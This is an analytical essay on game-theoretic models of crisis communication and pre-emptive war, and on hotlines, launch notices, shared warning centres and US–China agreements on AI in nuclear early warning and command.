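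The scheme works only if an arms race does fairly little harm to the side that says "Hawk". In the running example, both sides would attack if one said "Hawk" and the other said "Dove". With the same shares of each type, a fairly tough side that would lose only 5 by striking a peaceful rival expects about −38 from saying "Hawk" and −12 from saying "Dove". It would say "Dove" like everyone else, so nobody would learn anything. This kind of talk is probably more useful while governments are deciding whether to deploy new missiles than in a later crisis.

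Even before a crisis, diplomatic assurances have a mixed record. Baliga and Sjöström interpret Hitler's 1935 naval accord with Britain as a very tough side claiming to be peaceful. They think the 1963 test ban treaty may have been sincere on both sides.

### Why talk fails when both sides measure the same thing

Acharya and Ramsay also let the two countries in their model talk before acting, after each has formed a private reading of whether military technology favours the attacker. Their results are much less encouraging.

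Suppose both countries wait whenever their readings are above a certain level, and A's reading is barely above it. A wants to know whether B's reading is slightly above or slightly below that level. If it is below, B plans to attack and would much rather A waited. In the running example, B gets −20 by surprising A and −60 if both attack. B will therefore send whatever message keeps A waiting, so A learns nothing from the message in the one case where it needs to. A still sees about an even chance of attack, and strikes.

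Acharya and Ramsay prove by this reasoning that no exchange of messages can preserve peace in their game with whole-number readings, under the conditions that already ruled out peace without talk. In their other versions, talk fails if only one country can speak and it chooses from a finite list of messages. If both can speak but each has only two possible messages, their proof covers payoffs with a strike threshold below about 1/8. The running example's threshold is 1/3, so the proof doesn't settle whether a two-way exchange could preserve peace there. They did find a case in which talk works, but it requires an attacker to prefer that its rival also attack, which is hard to imagine in a war.

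The two sets of results are compatible. In the arms-race model, sides with different costs want different things from a conversation, which gives the fairly tough ones a reason to identify themselves. When both countries are measuring the same fact, a country whose measurement falls just above the dividing line has nearly the same stakes as one whose measurement falls just below it, so both would send the same messages.

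Automated warning has elements of both. How much a government wants a war depends largely on that government, and leaders may learn something about it by meeting. But much of what warning software estimates, such as how well a first strike would work, is a fact that both sides are trying to measure. False alarms make talk even less reliable, because B's leader may sincerely promise peace and be misled by a satellite hours later. Baliga and Sjöström themselves write that if the underlying problem is an imperfect warning system, cheap talk "cannot be the solution".

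A needs a message that a state planning an attack would find hard to send. In the tense case, a satellite alarm puts the chance of attack at 91 per cent. A calls B, and B denies that it is attacking. If a peaceful B would deny it 99 per cent of the time and an attacking B 95 per cent, the denial lowers A's estimate by less than half a percentage point.

Now suppose B can offer something A can check, such as the planned path of a research rocket. If a peaceful B could do this 95 per cent of the time and an attacking B only 2 per cent, A's estimate of the probability of an attack falls to about 17 per cent when B does so, well below A's strike threshold. But A has to check the evidence before the missiles would land.

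### Messages from someone who wants a war

A third party can use talk to cause a war. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström add to their model an extremist in country A who wants A to attack, knows how hostile A's government really is, and can make one public provocation. They give the example of Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped set off the Second Intifada.

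The table applies their solution to the population used earlier, in which hostility ranges from −80 to 20 and each side strikes half the time.

| | Without the extremist | With the extremist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A strikes | 50% | 68% |
| Chance that B strikes | 50% | 61% |
| Chance that both wait | 25% | 13% |

The extremist speaks only when A's government is wavering and a provocation would lead it to attack. B knows this, so it strikes after a provocation unless it is a committed dove, and A therefore does better by striking too. Silence doesn't reassure B either, because A may already be hostile enough to attack without encouragement. B therefore strikes 58 per cent of the time when the extremist says nothing.

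Everyone in the model knows that the extremist wants a war, but neither government can safely ignore the provocation alone, because each expects the other to react. Baliga and Sjöström add that nobody knows to what extent the two governments could defeat a provocation by exchanging messages of their own.

A forged video of B's leader ordering an attack could similarly cause a war if it spread publicly and each side expected the other to act on it. This could happen even if the forger knew nothing about either government and the video contained no real information. A's analysts might prove within minutes that the video was fake, but A would also need to know that B had reached the same conclusion and expected A to stay calm. A prompt joint statement would do more to establish this than two separate secret assessments.

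If only A's system receives faked data, B doesn't know that anything has happened, so it can't offer an explanation until A asks for one.

### Hotlines and launch notices

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It carries written messages, and Washington and Moscow still maintain it. A hotline saves time but does not make a denial more believable. A live conversation also lets each side hear the other respond, which avoids the endless confirmations of the electronic mail game.

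A hotline also helps only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to explain publicly what had happened, although the two militaries had a hotline.

In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. If side A reported a strange reading when it raised its alert, side B would have an innocent explanation. B couldn't verify the report, but the two sides could at least discuss the same event, and they can recover much more easily from a misreading they both know about.

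Launch notices are easier to verify. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives the other at least 24 hours' notice of every test of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the launch and impact areas. The rival can use its own sensors to confirm that one missile flew where it was supposed to. An attacker could disguise the start of an attack as a test, but a single missile heading for an empty part of the ocean would achieve little. The notice also has to reach the people watching the radar, which did not happen with the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Software that automatically matched notices to detections could help.

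Russia and China have their own agreement on launch notices, as do India and Pakistan. The United States and China have no comparable treaty, although China tested missiles over the Pacific in 2024 and in July 2026.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Its inspections had stopped in 2020, during the pandemic, and its data exchanges stopped in 2023, after Russia suspended participation. The hotline and the agreements of 1971 and 1988 don't depend on that treaty and appear to still be in force. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, expresses doubt that the Cold War approach to arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers with unresolved disputes.

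### The warning centre that never opened

The most ambitious plan was a shared warning centre. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where US and Russian officers would sit together and see missile-launch reports from both countries' warning systems. The two countries had tried something similar in Colorado around New Year 2000, when Russian officers joined Americans to guard against false alarms caused by the millennium bug.

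The Moscow centre never opened. The governments argued over taxes and who would be liable for any damage during the work, and then their relations deteriorated.

The data exchange would have come closer to creating common knowledge than any hotline, because each side's officers could have seen what the others were seeing. It would have helped most in identifying launches by other countries and covering gaps in one side's sensors. It would have been less useful if A's satellites had reported missiles coming from B while B's data showed nothing, because B would have left its own missiles out of the data if it were really attacking.

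### Channels for AI incidents

Newer plans focus on the United States and China. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, US officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments then announced such a channel. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though China's one-page statement gave few details.

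According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), US and Chinese specialists warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. They urged both governments to prepare for this. A communication channel could help if the country responsible reported the incident before the other detected it, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also claim an accident once discovered.

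Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements include no way to enforce or verify them, and prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control. By that standard, using the arrangements regularly matters more than how they are worded. If A's officers have called about fifty minor faults and each explanation has proved true, they have some basis for judging the fifty-first explanation.

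Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue for routine contact in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, is developing CATALINK, a global communications system meant to keep working during a crisis. A more reliable line would make it less likely that silence was caused by a broken connection, but it couldn't show whether the person speaking was telling the truth.

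### Promises about how states will use AI

The table compares proposals that deal with AI directly.

| Proposal | Status at the end of 2026 | What both sides would know | Could a rival verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 US–Chinese statement on nuclear use | Political statement | Both leaders endorse human control | No |
| UN resolutions on AI and nuclear weapons | Adopted but not binding | Which governments support limits | No |
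| National fail-safe reviews | Each government decides | Nothing, unless it publishes the findings | Not from outside |
| Publishing test results | Proposal | How the system performed in tests | Only if it can repeat the tests |
| Publishing alert rules | Proposal | How a state says it will respond | Partly, by watching its alerts |

Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that it was a win to get the same sentence about human control into both governments' accounts of the 2024 meeting, but he wouldn't call it an agreement. Making the promise more concrete would require each country to understand how the other's military uses AI, which both keep secret.

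The 2024 statement also leaves out early warning. Chris McGuire, another former US official, says on the same programme that keeping AI out of nuclear command systems entirely would be "profoundly wrong", because AI could greatly improve warning and detection. So A learns from the statement that a person in B's government will make the decision, but not what that person's screen will show, and A still fears a mistaken report.

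A later understanding is broader but vaguer. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

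*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) suggests extending the 2024 promise to every nuclear-armed state. If they can't agree on a joint statement, each could make its own. Messmer also wants talks in which these states explain what AI does in their military systems. Such talks would be more useful than another promise about launch decisions if they covered early warning, where a rival's mistakes are hardest to predict.

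In 2025 the UN General Assembly also adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Because the votes are public, a resolution creates common knowledge of how each government voted, in this case that the two largest nuclear powers objected.

### Reviews, test results and alert rules

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent check of whether a country's nuclear systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls for reviews that cover AI in all nuclear-armed states. The organisation argues that promises of human control are not enough if leaders rely on AI-produced assessments or have too little time to do anything else.

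A review can make a system safer even if no other country hears about it, but the rival may remain just as afraid. In an earlier example, A believed that B acted on every alarm and that B's system raised a false one every 10,000 hours. An alarm from A's own satellites therefore meant a 50 per cent chance of attack. Suppose a review leads B's engineers to cut false alarms tenfold. If A knows about the improvement and believes it, A estimates only about a 10 per cent chance of attack after the same alarm, and waits. Otherwise, it still estimates 50 per cent and strikes. B gains the full benefit only if it also knows that A has been reassured, since otherwise it will still fear that A might strike out of fear.

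Publishing test results could provide that reassurance. Perry World House notes that many AI standards and testing methods come from private companies and are already partly public, so governments could refer to them in an agreement more easily than to a classified programme. But good results on public tests may not predict how a system would perform in a nuclear crisis. Messmer warns that there is very little data from such crises. A rival also can't be sure that the software a government tested is the software it has installed.

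Two governments could reduce the first problem by writing a set of imaginary crises together and each running its own software on them. Each would learn how the other's program reacted to the same events, including to an alert by its rival. This might expose a program that counted every response as new evidence of attack, though it wouldn't prove how either program would behave in a real crisis.

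Alert rules are easier to check because other countries can often see alerts. Suppose B announces that it will raise its alert by one level whenever A does, and has followed that rule in every exercise for ten years. A then has good evidence that B's next alert is a response to its own, so it has no reason to triple its estimate of the odds that B will attack. The announcement has to be public or addressed to A, because if A only infers the rule from secret intelligence, B may still worry that A will misread its alert.

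### What disclosure gives away

The same rule would also let B disguise preparations for an attack as a response to one of A's exercises. And once A knows how much evidence B's software requires, A can try to keep the evidence of its own preparations just below that amount. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this kind of problem helps explain why arms control is so rare, because inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival may also reveal weaknesses it can exploit.

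Whether a side should disclose its alert rules depends on why its rival might attack. Suppose that if B published its rules, the chance of A attacking out of fear would fall from 3 per cent to 2. If B's warning system would detect such an attack in time for B to get −60, disclosure gains B an average of 0.6 points. But if A had already decided to attack, it could use the rules to avoid detection half the time, leaving B with −100 instead of −60. If the chance of such a planned attack is 1 per cent, B loses an average of 0.2 points this way and should still publish. If the chance is 5 per cent, B loses 1 point and should keep the rules secret. The loss is greater if disclosure also tempts A to attack when it would otherwise have held back.

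Baliga and Sjöström find a related problem with arms inspections. In their 2011 model, a fearful rival attacks a country it knows is armed, and a greedy one attacks a country it knows is unarmed. A country that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces may be safest if it reveals nothing, so compulsory inspections can cause an attack that the rival's uncertainty would have prevented. But if everyone knows that the rival is only fearful, an unarmed country should invite inspectors, and a refusal suggests that the country is armed.

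A government might publish only its warning system's false-alarm rate, since a low one would calm a fearful rival. It would keep the rate of missed attacks secret, because a high one would encourage a greedy rival. This is safer than publishing the program itself, which a rival could test with faked data until it found some that fooled it. But reducing one error tends to increase the other, so an unusually low false-alarm rate may still suggest to a greedy rival that it could attack unnoticed.

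Governments could also disclose their alert rules after a crisis. Beforehand, B could publish a digital fingerprint of its rules, a short code that doesn't reveal them but would no longer match if anyone changed them. After the crisis, B could release the rules, and A could check them against the code and B's behaviour. This would come too late to reassure A during that crisis, and B would have to replace any rules an attacker could exploit. But over several crises, A could learn whether B's alerts usually followed the rules B had set in advance.
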